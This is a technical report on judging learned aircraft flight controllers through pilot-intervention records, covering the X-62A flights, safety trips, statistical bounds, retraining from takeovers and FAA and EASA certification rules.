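The system-failure measure would work poorly for learned flight control. A network that lets the aircraft drift in a crosswind may be running as its developers built it, with every sensor working, so there may be no malfunction to report. The department's definition includes "degraded" performance, but a company could argue that a bad decision doesn't count as that.

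The braking measure is a better model because it uses a physical threshold, so the count doesn't depend on how nervous the driver was. Companies must also report how the software classified the object it braked for, how far away the object was and how fast the car was closing on it. A flight test team could similarly log every bank angle or descent rate above a set value near the ground, whether or not a pilot took over.

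### The X-62A flights

The X-62A flights are the main public case of learned controllers flying a full-size jet. In December 2022, developers in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it over several days. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), they had gone from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) reports 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents. ACE shared these flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, so the 12 can't simply be added to ACE's own total.

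That total is 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to the Pentagon update covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, then to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

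The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

This is a narrower claim than "no interventions in 21 flights". It covers only the dogfights, and nobody has published how many of the flights included one. For the earlier flights, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, as saying that the pilots never had to take control from the AI. Together the two statements cover the whole series, but the second is a reporter's paraphrase. Both concern what pilots "had to" do, so they don't rule out takeovers that a pilot chose to make and later judged unnecessary.

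Sources also disagree about whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfight phase. The Pentagon and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* give the same dates, which run through September, the month of the dogfights. Kohler also gives 21 as the total when describing the progress from the first installation to the dogfights. The 21 flights probably include the dogfights. If they don't, the real total is somewhat higher and has not been published.

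The pilots had little time to intervene in the closest passes. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. DefenseScoop reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something. The aircraft then needs time to respond. A safety pilot would have had to judge the pass well before the closest point, so inaction in the last second provides almost no evidence about the controller.

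### Protection that acts before the pilot

The X-62A also has automatic protection that could have made a pilot's intervention unnecessary. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety trips monitor more than 200 limits and stabilise the aircraft before handing control to the safety pilot. The designers proved the system in the late 1990s, and the ACE team left it unchanged.

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and an ACE safety pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He credited the trips with keeping every test point at low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The trips also speed up development. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours.

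No public source gives the number of safety trips during the ACE flights. The statement that nobody used the safety switch is consistent with none or with dozens. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in the official video as saying that the agents broke no training rules. That is encouraging evidence about their behaviour, but the training rules are not the same as the 200 limits.

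Monitor trips and pilot interventions have to be counted together because where the limit is set affects who acts first. Suppose a controller strays toward a limit on 10 of 100 flights. With the limit set far out, the pilot acts first on eight of those flights and the monitor on two. The team then moves the limit inward, and the monitor acts first on nine, leaving one to the pilot. The intervention rate has fallen from 8 percent to 1 percent although the controller hasn't changed, and the combined total is still 10. In practice the total might rise, because a tighter limit would also catch some deviations that the controller was about to correct.

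The Guardrails flights of September 2024, in which Singletary and colleagues tested blended protection on the X-62A, show how much unsafe pilot input a protective system can hide. In one test the human pilot, as instructed, commanded hard rolls toward a geofence, a boundary in the air, for about 25 seconds. The system had almost full control throughout and kept the aircraft parallel to the boundary. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits, and the system took control each time and returned it afterwards.

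If a learned controller had sent the same commands, the aircraft would have flown much the same path. A safety pilot would have seen it stay inside the boundary and had little reason to take over. The intervention log could then show no interventions, even though the controller had spent much of the flight commanding the aircraft to leave the test range.

The only pilot takeover that Singletary and colleagues mention ended a test after about 140 seconds. They give no safety reason for it, so it was probably planned and would count as a disengagement but not an intervention.

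The protection system itself had small flaws. The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the system used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A team that did not log the blending could mistake either effect for a weakness in the controller.

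Limiting the load factor was partly meant to prevent safety trips, so a blending system can reduce the number of trips, just as trips can reduce the number of interventions. The safest way to count is to treat each deviation as one event, label it with whatever acted first, and publish the total with the settings. For blended control, an event can start when λ, the backup's share of control, rises above a chosen value and end when λ falls back below it. The limits leave a margin, so not every such event is a failure, and the team still needs replay to judge which ones mattered.

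The closest public evidence on a learned controller under a similar safety filter on this aircraft is still the simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*.

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced the latest flights of a learned controller on the X-62A. It said students at the Test Pilot School had flown the company's missile-evasion AI in over 100 test points, in a project called Have Remy. The Aviationist noted that it was unclear how the flights and training cycles fitted together. Lockheed described the transfer from simulation to flight as robust, but did not say how many flights, safety trips or pilot interventions there were.

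### How much a clean record proves

Suppose, generously, that all 21 ACE flights were free of interventions. If the chance of an intervention is p on every flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely. The *95 percent upper bound* is the value of p at which the chance of such a record has dropped to 5 percent:

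(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If flights are independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the intervention rate after 21 flights without an intervention is about 13 percent. A controller that needed an intervention on one flight in eight would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing all 21 without one.

| Clean flights | 95% upper bound on the chance per flight |
|---|---|
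| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 flights, 3 ÷ n approximates the bound well. The record cannot rule out a bad controller whose true rate is below roughly this bound. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

The 13 percent figure applies to an ACE controller only if the software and the conditions stayed the same, but both changed. Kohler reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, and The War Zone describes almost daily reprogramming. Defense One reports that Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, told reporters the team could upload changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. The conditions changed as the flights moved from simulated opponents to nose-to-nose passes with a real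 one.

The number of changed lines of code doesn't show how much the controllers' behaviour changed. Retraining can replace every weight in a network without altering any of it, and a small edit to the code that feeds the network data can have a large effect. A record of which version flew each test point would be more useful.

If each of seven versions had flown three of the 21 flights without intervention, the bound for each version would be 63 percent. A version that flew only once would have a bound of 95 percent. If the flights were independent, pooling them still gives a valid bound on the average chance of intervention across all 21, but the average can hide a bad final version. If the first 20 flights used software that never needed intervention and the last used a version that needed it half the time, there would still be a 50 percent chance of recording no interventions.

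Flights with earlier versions probably provide some evidence about later ones, since the versions had a lot in common. But the developer would have to show how similar the versions were before anyone could say how much evidence those flights provide.

The same arithmetic applies to test points, but with more risk of counting the same evidence twice. Nobody has said that all of Have Remy's test points were free of interventions, but if they were, 100 of them would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the intervention rate per test point. Many of them may have shared a flight, a version and weather, so they would be worth fewer than 100 independent trials.

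### Proving that failures are rare

Javorsek's briefing gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to prove that a self-driving vehicle is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The slides don't show the working, but it uses the same idea as the bound for clean flights. If failures happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of none in T miles is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5 percent gives:

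T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

RAND used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. With one death, they would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

The figure therefore concerns deaths, while Javorsek's proposed measure counts disengagements. Disengagements are much more common, so a team can measure their rate with far less flying. But the briefing gives no evidence that a controller with fewer disengagements also has fewer fatal accidents, and the first could easily fall without the second. For example, a developer might eliminate hundreds of harmless takeovers during taxiing without fixing a rare, deadly fault.

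The problem is harder in aviation because regulators expect the worst failures to be extremely rare. To show a rate below one per billion hours, a fleet would need to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take about 3,000 years to fly that many hours.

Test flying can still rule out common problems. If Javorsek's squadrons flew 5,000 hours without a particular failure, they could bound its rate at about one per 1,700 hours. California now requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles in each phase of testing, together with a structured safety argument. If a given failure did not occur in those miles, the bound would be about one per 17,000 miles. Such a test could well reveal a serious recurring fault.

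Simulation can supply many more missions. Lockheed trained its missile-evasion AI on billions of simulated missions, and a billion clean missions would give a bound of about three in a billion. But that bound would apply only to the simulated aircraft. Hefron told reporters that the ACE flights had revealed gaps between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One.

### Whether a change to the controller helped

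Most test teams have a more modest question than whether failures are one in a billion. They want to know whether the latest change made the controller better. In the invented log, the old version failed on 5 percent of flights. Suppose the developer changes it and the new version completes 50 flights without a failure, including any that pilots missed. If nothing had improved, the chance of this would be:

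0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percent

About one in 13 useless changes would look this good by luck. The team needs 59 clean flights to bring that chance below 5 percent. It is 5.1 percent with 58 and 4.8 percent with 59.

Even this assumes that the old rate was exactly 5 percent, but ten failures in 200 flights are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2.4 to 9 percent. A fairer comparison treats both sets of flights as samples. If the change made no difference, the ten failures were equally likely to fall on any of the 250 flights, and the chance that all ten would fall among the first 200 is about 10 percent. The team would need 69 flights without a failure after the change to bring that chance below 5 percent.

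One failure in the new flights does not prove that the change was useless. If the change halved the failure rate to 2.5 percent, the new version would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure, so a team that insists on a perfect run would usually reject it. To detect partial improvements, comparing the two versions' failure rates over several hundred flights is better than waiting for a perfect run.

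The team should also choose the number of flights in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually get 59 clean flights in a row, even if the system has not improved.

### When the rate changes but the controller does not

Weather alone can make a controller appear to improve. Suppose 60 of the 200 invented flights ended with a crosswind landing, and the controller failed on six of those landings, or 10 percent. The other four failures were unrelated to wind, so they amount to 2 percent of all flights. The table applies these two rates to two sets of 200 flights, one calmer and one windier.

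| Flights (invented) | Crosswind landings | Crosswind failures | Other failures | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 60 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| Calm season | 20 | 2 | 4 | 3% |
| Windy season | 120 | 12 | 4 | 8% |

The controller is equally good in every row. A team that installed an update just before the calm season would see failures drop by 40 percent and might well credit the update.

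A better controller can even get a worse rate. Suppose a new version fails on 8 percent of crosswind landings instead of 10, and has other failures on 1.5 percent of flights instead of 2. In the windy season, it would fail about 12.6 times in 200 flights on average, or 6.3 percent, which is worse than the original 5 percent even though both kinds of failure have become less likely.

The remedy is to calculate a rate for each condition and apply all the rates to one agreed mix:

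adjusted rate = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here rₖ is the failure rate in condition k and wₖ is that condition's share of the agreed mix. With 30 percent crosswind landings, as in the original log, the new version's adjusted rate is 3.9 percent, which can fairly be compared with 5 percent. The team has to choose the conditions before seeing the results, for the same reason it has to choose its categories of intervention early. It also needs enough flights in each condition, because six failures in 60 crosswind landings are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 20 percent.

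Adjustment can't help with conditions that nobody has flown. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or contested environments. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the aircraft. Until it flies with one, its record can't be used to estimate how a learned controller would cope with a false or missing radar contact.

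## Retraining, revising procedures and flying further tests

An intervention rate can show that a controller has a problem, but not what to do about it. The test team has to go back to the individual events, find out what caused each one and choose a remedy. They may retrain the controller, write a new checklist, tighten a limit, fly more tests or, for some events, leave the software unchanged.

### Choosing a remedy

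Joslin maps what is known or foreseeable to better algorithms and procedures, and the rest to more flight tests. In Defense Acquisition, he describes the extra flights as "additional learning opportunities" for the AI system, but a controller with frozen weights does not learn while flying. Someone has to retrain it on the recordings, and the team then has to test the result on different flights.

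His mapping depends on how familiar the situation was and leaves out the cause. For example, a better algorithm won't repair a blocked airspeed sensor, even if the blockage was foreseeable.

The team can also leave the controller as it is and restrict the operating conditions, for example by lowering the crosswind limit from 20 knots to 10. This takes effect the same day, but it rules out some useful flying. It also only works for conditions the crew can check in advance, such as wind before landing, and not for unexpected events such as a vehicle driving onto the runway.

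The team can also keep a person on the task. Joslin told flight testers that intervention records should identify the tasks that still need a human. That person will not catch every failure, though, just as pilots missed two of the controller's ten failures in the invented log.

### Deciding what to fix first

PIRS ranks events by severity and takes no account of how often they happen. A team can combine the two by adding up, for each kind of event:

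priority = Σ (chance of a breach without a person) × (cost of the consequence)

The chance of a breach in each case is the share of its replays that end in one. In the invented log, the shares for crosswind landings, including the two that pilots missed, add up to 3.77 expected breaches. The total is 1.88 for rising speed, 1.00 for the vehicle, 0.72 for the lost airspeed data and zero for slow taxiing. Using the shares directly also avoids disagreement about where to set the cut-off.

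The severity weights are a matter of judgment, but the order depends little on them. If all the crosswind landings count as emergencies, they rank first under any weights that make an emergency at least as bad as an abnormal condition. Rising speed would rank above the vehicle only if an emergency were less than 1.88 times as bad as an abnormal condition, which few people would accept.

Frequency is a poor guide for events that have happened only once. One event in 200 flights is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent. Putting a temporary measure in place after the first emergency of any kind is safer than waiting for a second one to establish the rate.

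### Finding where the fault began

Suppose a learned controller lands an aircraft using a camera. The camera measures the distance from the runway centreline, and an estimator combines this with other sensor readings. The network turns the estimate into a rudder command, and an actuator moves the rudder. If the pilot takes over with the aircraft four metres right of the centreline, the fault could be anywhere along this chain:

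| Where the fault began | What the recording shows before the takeover |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera reports 0 m, but the pilot could see that the aircraft was well to the right |
| State estimate | The camera reports 4 m, but the estimate is 1 m |
| Learned policy | The estimate is 4 m, but the network commands almost no rudder |
| Actuator | The network commands full left rudder, but the rudder moves only halfway |
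| Interface | The controller is accurately following a line that differs from the one on the pilot's display |

Only the sensing fault needs evidence from outside the recorded chain. The pilot's account can serve as that evidence, though video or a surveyed satellite position would be more precise.

The first discrepancy in the chain may not be the only one. An engineer can check for others by correcting the faulty value and running the network again. If the network commands the right amount of rudder when it receives the true 4 metres, retraining it would be a waste of time. If it still commands almost none, both the estimate and the network need fixing.

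Conrad and colleagues used a similar swap in their simulated drone study to isolate the effect of the network's memory. In flights without an override, they replaced the memory with the one from the matching overridden flight at the moment when the network would have regained control. They left the aircraft's position and current sensor readings unchanged. Later collisions rose by 4.6 percent, so the altered memory was harmful on its own, although the altered flight path also contributed to collisions in the overridden flights. Wiping the memory whenever the network regained control made collisions more likely, because the network also lost useful information.

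An engineer who looks only at the last command before a takeover may find nothing wrong with it. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that in real human interventions, the quality of the immediate action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. The takeovers differed in that progress toward the goal had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. If safety pilots behave the same way, engineers should examine the recording of a crosswind drift from well before the pilot took over.

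The fault may even lie in the training. After their drone had flown successfully, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a bug in the simulator that had trained its network. They kept the network, accepting somewhat worse performance, so that all their flights would remain comparable. Changing the network's inputs or its training programme usually meant retraining from scratch, which took several hours of computing. For a small research drone, losing comparability between flights would probably have mattered more than the computing time.

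### How takeovers become training data

The simplest way to train a network from human flying is to record a pilot doing the task and adjust the weights to reduce the average of:

‖network's command − pilot's command‖²

A good pilot rarely strays far from the centreline, so these demonstrations include few examples of returning to it. After a small error, the network may enter a situation that its training data doesn't cover and make a larger error. DAgger, short for data aggregation, addresses this by collecting expert commands for the situations the network gets into. *UniIntervene++* (2026) briefly describes a variant called HG-DAgger, in which the human supervisor decides when to take over. The developer adds the supervisor's commands to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

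Only some of the seconds around a takeover are worth training a controller to copy. A controller might drift for eight seconds before the pilot takes over, hesitates briefly, corrects the drift in four seconds and then flies on for another ten out of caution. *RePO-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot arms, warns against treating the stretch that led to the failure, here the eight seconds of drift, as expert behaviour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training a shared controller across 96 robots, with the moments around the switch in control filtered out to reduce the effect of hesitation and abrupt movements.

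The cautious ten seconds at the end are also a problem. According to *AutoIntervene* (2026), operators who switch by hand may keep control after the robot has recovered, which dilutes the correction with situations the network already handles. After two rounds of training, a system that returned control automatically had a higher average success rate than manual switching. In the simulated task in *RaC* (2025), ending each attempt as soon as the person finished correcting also gave better results than letting the robot continue. Perhaps only the four seconds of correction in the pilot's takeover are useful, then.

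Joslin's rule that every intervention must be validated is just as important for training as for counting. If a developer trained on takeovers by pilots who were impatient with slow taxiing, the network would learn to taxi faster. A pilot may fly even a justified takeover poorly. For this reason, *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad corrections.

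Another approach, covered in *UniIntervene++*, applies a penalty when a takeover begins, and the network learns how to avoid it. This method no longer needs the pilot's correction to be good, but it still depends on a sound decision to take over, because a nervous pilot could otherwise train the controller to avoid something harmless.

### The quadrotor landing study

A 2023 study applied these ideas to a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, landing on a pad. It built on simulated landings like those in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), where any landing within half a metre of the centre counted as a success.

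A person flew ten demonstration landings from different starting positions. The researchers trained a small network to imitate them, then let it fly while the person supervised. An indoor motion-capture system gave the network the aircraft's position relative to the pad, so the experiment did not test landing by camera.

The main novelty was a signal telling the supervisor when the network was unsure. The researchers measured this with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off random units in the network, in this case a quarter of the units in two of its three hidden layers. Developers normally use it only during training. Here it stayed on in flight, and the computer ran each input through the network 1,000 times with different units switched off. The drone flew the average command, and the spread of the 1,000 commands served as the estimate of uncertainty:

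uncertainty = standard deviation of u₁, u₂, …, u₁₀₀₀

As the uncertainty rose, more lights came on, and above a maximum threshold a buzzer sounded to signal that the supervisor should intervene. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, based on the demonstration flights. The supervisor could also take over without a signal. The researchers retrained the network after interventions from four starting positions.

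| Who or what flew | Reported average distance from the centre of the pad |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 12.7 cm |
| Network trained on demonstrations only | 26.8 cm |
| Network after interventions | 5.3 cm |
| Three conventional controllers | 11.7 to 18.0 cm |

The 5.3 cm figure doesn't fit the study's other results. After interventions, the average landing point was 6.8 cm off in one direction and 3.0 cm in the other, or about 7.5 cm from the centre, and the average miss can't be smaller than that. The root-mean-square miss, calculated from the separate figures for each direction, was about 13 cm after interventions, compared with about 30 cm before them and 14 cm for the human. The interventions probably more than halved the error, but they only made the network about as good as its human teacher.

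A ground robot then towed the pad at about 0.25 metres per second. The conventional controllers and the network trained on the fixed pad all missed it. After three more interventions and a short retraining, the network landed on it. This is a striking result for so little data, but the study gives no success rate over repeated attempts, and nobody had redesigned the conventional controllers for a moving pad.

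The study also can't show whether the lights and buzzer helped. Testing this would require a comparison with a supervisor who intervened without them, or with a network that received the same amount of additional ordinary demonstration.

### From a landing pad to an orchard

Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025) applied learning from interventions outdoors in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*. Their drone used a camera to fly between rows of trees, with a conventional system holding its height and speed while a learned network steered. The pilot, too, could only steer. When pilots had full control, they sometimes flew above the trees or very slowly, and the training results were inconsistent.

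The pilot's first demonstrations supplied 23,557 examples. The next three rounds added 5,193, 2,507 and 630 from interventions. In the six training rows, the average intervention rate fell below 10 percent after three rounds. The pilot compared three controllers without knowing which one was flying, which was sensible because trust affects takeovers so much.

The shrinking numbers are a good sign for the controller, but they also gradually leave the method with less training data, because the remaining failures are rare and each flight provides fewer examples of them. The pilot also watched the drone directly rather than through its camera. A person may swerve to avoid a branch that the camera can't see, and the network then receives a correction with no visible reason for it. Wei and colleagues found that the network still learned well.

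Some newer systems rely less on the human supervisor. *UniIntervene++* uses a second piece of software to time takeovers and keeps a person only as a safety backstop. In *AeroRSI* (2026), the controller of a drone that follows spoken or written directions tries out possible corrections to its own failures, and the system keeps those from which the current controller can successfully continue the flight. This avoids teaching the controller a manoeuvre that only an expert could complete, but no outside expert checks what it learns.

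### Why training records cannot also be the test

A controller retrained on a set of takeovers should do better in the situations that led to them. Such an improvement shows that the training worked, but the network may only have memorised those situations. In Wei and colleagues' study, all the controllers flew less far without help in rows they had not trained in. The team's own controller completed a row of a new walnut orchard alone, but needed the pilot's help in a narrower, more overgrown row of almonds.

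Records from supervised training can also show improvement when the controller is no better at flying alone, because the supervisor was flying part of the time. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's success rate rose from 73.6 to 94.0 percent over three rounds of training in which an expert supervised and partly flew it. The researchers then tested the resulting controllers on 180 missions without the expert or any automatic protection. The controller from the first round succeeded on 21.1 percent, and the later ones on only 11.1 to 15.6 percent.

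Leaving out the flights with interventions also gives misleading results. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains why, using the example of hospitals that phone patients to prevent readmissions. Evaluating a prediction model on all patients is misleading because the calls change what happens to some of them, but evaluating it only on patients who weren't called is also misleading because hospitals don't choose whom to call at random. Pilots don't take over at random either. In the invented log, the 188 flights without an intervention include only two of the ten failures, which gives a failure rate of 1.1 percent, while the true rate for the log is 5 percent.

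Hospitals can pause the calls for a while to get an unbiased result. A test team can't ask a safety pilot to let the aircraft crash, so it has to test without interventions in simulation or with a drone it can afford to lose. In *Aero-VPA*, at least 72 percent of the unprotected missions ended in a crash.

The team should split records into training and test sets by whole flights, or preferably by whole days. A ten-second takeover filmed at 30 frames per second produces 300 nearly identical images, and a random split would fill the test set with near-copies of training images. The team should make the split before anyone studies the events. It should also replace test cases that it has used several times, because developers who keep adjusting a controller until it passes the same test are fitting the controller to that test, even if the network never trains on the test data.

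### How a buzzer changes the record

When lights and a buzzer prompt the supervisor, the number of interventions depends partly on the warning system's settings. Suppose a team adds a buzzer to the aircraft in the invented log. It sounds on 40 of the next 200 flights, and pilots take over in response on 20 of those 40. The number of interventions would rise from 12 to at least 20 with the same controller. Raising the buzzer's threshold would lower it again.

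The opposite error, a silent buzzer when the network is wrong, is more dangerous. Retraining in the quadrotor study reduced the network's uncertainty by a factor of five, so a supervisor would hear the buzzer less often. But the signal measures only how much the network's outputs vary, and consistent outputs can still be wrong. Supervisors who rely on the buzzer may watch less closely when it is silent. The team would then record fewer interventions and miss more of the failures that matter.

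The log should therefore include the uncertainty, the threshold, the time of each signal and whether the pilot acted before or after it. The team could also switch the signal off on randomly chosen flights and record when it would have sounded. The pilot could still take over on those flights. The difference between the two groups of flights would show how much the signal affected the count.

### Re-testing a changed controller

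The team starts re-testing by replaying each recorded failure with the new software. For the invented log, the team would replay all ten failures, each with varied wind and sensor noise. If the new version still drifts off the runway in these runs, it can go straight back to the developer. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because the new version may have trained on the same events.

The next step is to try new cases of the same kind. For crosswind drift, these would include other runways, weights and wind directions, with gusts that the developer did not choose. The tests should also include real cases that the team kept out of training.

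The team then has to check whether retraining made anything else worse. The most efficient way is to run the old and new versions through identical simulated flights. Suppose the new version fixes 40 failures in 10,000 flights but fails on 15 that the old one completed. The overall result is better, but engineers need to look at all 15 individually because one of them could be an emergency that never occurred before.

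Matched flights also make it easier to rule out luck, because only the flights with different results matter. If two versions are equally good, each of these flights is as likely to favour one as the other. In *Aero-VPA*, a controller trained with expert corrections succeeded on 12 missions where controllers trained only on demonstrations failed, and the reverse never happened. The chance of such a one-sided result in either direction is:

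2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005

The same kind of comparison showed that a second round of training had made the controller worse. Its success rate fell from 21.1 to 12.8 percent. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

Real flights come last, beginning in mild conditions. Dozens of flights without an intervention may be needed to show an improvement, and if the problem was crosswind drift, only crosswind landings count. Flying the old and new versions on the same day helps because they meet similar weather. This is practical on the X-62A, where engineers switched between algorithms in minutes during the December 2022 tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

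The flights also test the simulator. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes how engineers in the Have Remy missile-evasion project replayed the recorded data after each flight and looked for differences between predicted and actual behaviour before updating the software. This fast cycle saves a lot of time, but a team that changes the controller after every flight needs to automate its simulated checks, or it will end up flying versions that nobody has compared with the previous ones.

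### Remedies for the invented log

Suppose the team has now traced the cause of each kind of event in the invented log. The causes below are invented too.

| Event (invented log) | Cause | Remedy | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow taxiing | Impatient pilots | No change to the controller; let pilots taxi by hand and label it as routine | None |
| Rising speed in descent | The network reduces thrust too late | Retrain; until then, brief crews to slow down before descending | Descents at different weights, then other phases of flight |
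| Crosswind drift on landing | The training simulator's gusts were too gentle | Correct the simulator and retrain; until then, lower the crosswind limit | Both missed cases, new gusts, then real crosswind landings |
| Vehicle on the runway | No sensor on the aircraft detects vehicles | Keep a person watching the runway; consider adding a sensor | Simulated and staged obstructions, to see whether the person reacts in time |
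| Lost airspeed data in the climb | A blocked sensor; the network trusted its reading | Detect the fault, add a backup estimate and write a procedure | Simulated sensor failures, then the same at a safe altitude |

The developer would need to address slow taxiing only if the customer needed the aircraft to taxi faster. That would be a new requirement, and the team would have to test the faster taxiing for safety like any other change.

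The procedure for crosswind landings also needs to change, because the pilots missed two of the six failures. The team could tell them to take over whenever the aircraft is more than a set distance from the centreline, and have a second crew member call out the distance. The new rule will probably lead to more unneeded interventions, so later counts won't be comparable with the original 12.

In the case of the vehicle, retraining would achieve nothing, because a network can't respond to something that none of its inputs show. Under Joslin's mapping, this event might call for further flight tests, since nobody had trained the controller for it, but more flights would only produce more takeovers.

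The loss of airspeed data would need several remedies even if the network had been trained on thousands of airspeed failures. That training might have prepared it for a missing reading but not for a believable wrong one, which a blocked sensor can produce. The pilot's improvised response can become the first draft of a procedure, but it has worked only once, so other pilots should try it in a simulator before it goes into the manual.

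## Intervention records as certification evidence

An aviation authority must still approve a controller after a company has retrained and re-tested it. The FAA's roadmap for learned software does not mention pilot interventions. EASA's overview of its plans covers a person's ability to override the software, but not how often people do so. A company that wants its intervention log to count as evidence therefore has to explain what the log proves.

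### What certification asks for

Joslin writes in Defense Acquisition that the manufacturer shows that the aircraft complies with the rules, and that the authority "finds" compliance, meaning it examines the evidence and decides whether it is enough.

For each new system, engineers list the ways in which a failure could affect the flight, called *failure conditions*, and classify them by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. US and European guidance for large airliners uses these targets:

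| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | May happen during an aircraft's life | D |
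| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software, and it depends partly on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for software that could make a small drone lose control, while the same failure on an airliner would normally call for level A.

Intervention rates do not fit easily into this system. The probability targets mainly apply to equipment that breaks. Engineers do not normally calculate the chance that software contains a mistake. They rely on the assurance level to keep mistakes out. A learned controller may drift in a crosswind without any broken part, so its failure rate in a test log has no standard place in the safety assessment. PIRS scores do not fit either, because a score of 5 or 6 could describe a hazardous or a catastrophic failure, and the targets for those differ by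 a factor of 100.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned software. They require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The agency still lacks agreed methods for showing that learned software meets these requirements. In 2024 it estimated that methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to publish position papers in early 2026 on particular uses of AI and gave no date for formal advisory circulars. Until such methods exist, each applicant works out its own criteria with the FAA in an *issue paper*.

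An applicant could propose intervention records in an issue paper. The roadmap lists a possible industry standard for testing some learned systems as "black boxes", by their behaviour alone, and an intervention log is evidence of that kind. The FAA is also studying a framework called the Overarching Properties, which has three parts:

- **Intent.** The developer has correctly defined what the system should do.
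- **Correctness.** The system does it under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Anything else it does is harmless.

An intervention can reveal a fault in correctness, intent or innocuity. In the invented log, the crosswind drifts are failures of correctness. The vehicle on the runway points to a failure of intent if nobody had decided whether the controller or the pilot should look out for vehicles. A clean log is weakest as evidence of innocuity, which the FAA considers the largest challenge for AI, because harmful behaviour may appear only in conditions that the flights never met.

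The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no human involvement in real time. A learned controller with a pilot ready to take over would probably be Level 2, but without the pilot it would be Level 3.

EASA's guidance for such controllers is not yet binding. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, contains a first set of objectives for Levels 1 and 2, which EASA describes as not definitive. It covers only some machine learning techniques. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, which is how controllers in this field are usually trained. It also adds Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

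A blog post about the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says that oversight at Level 3 comes either from a remote person who steps in when the system raises an alert or from an independent monitoring system. If that is right, intervention counts would be much less informative at this level. With a remote person, the count would depend on when the system raises alerts, and with an independent system there would be no human interventions to count.

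EASA has also begun writing rules. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply these specifications to each area of aviation, but EASA's September list of recent work includes only the first proposal.

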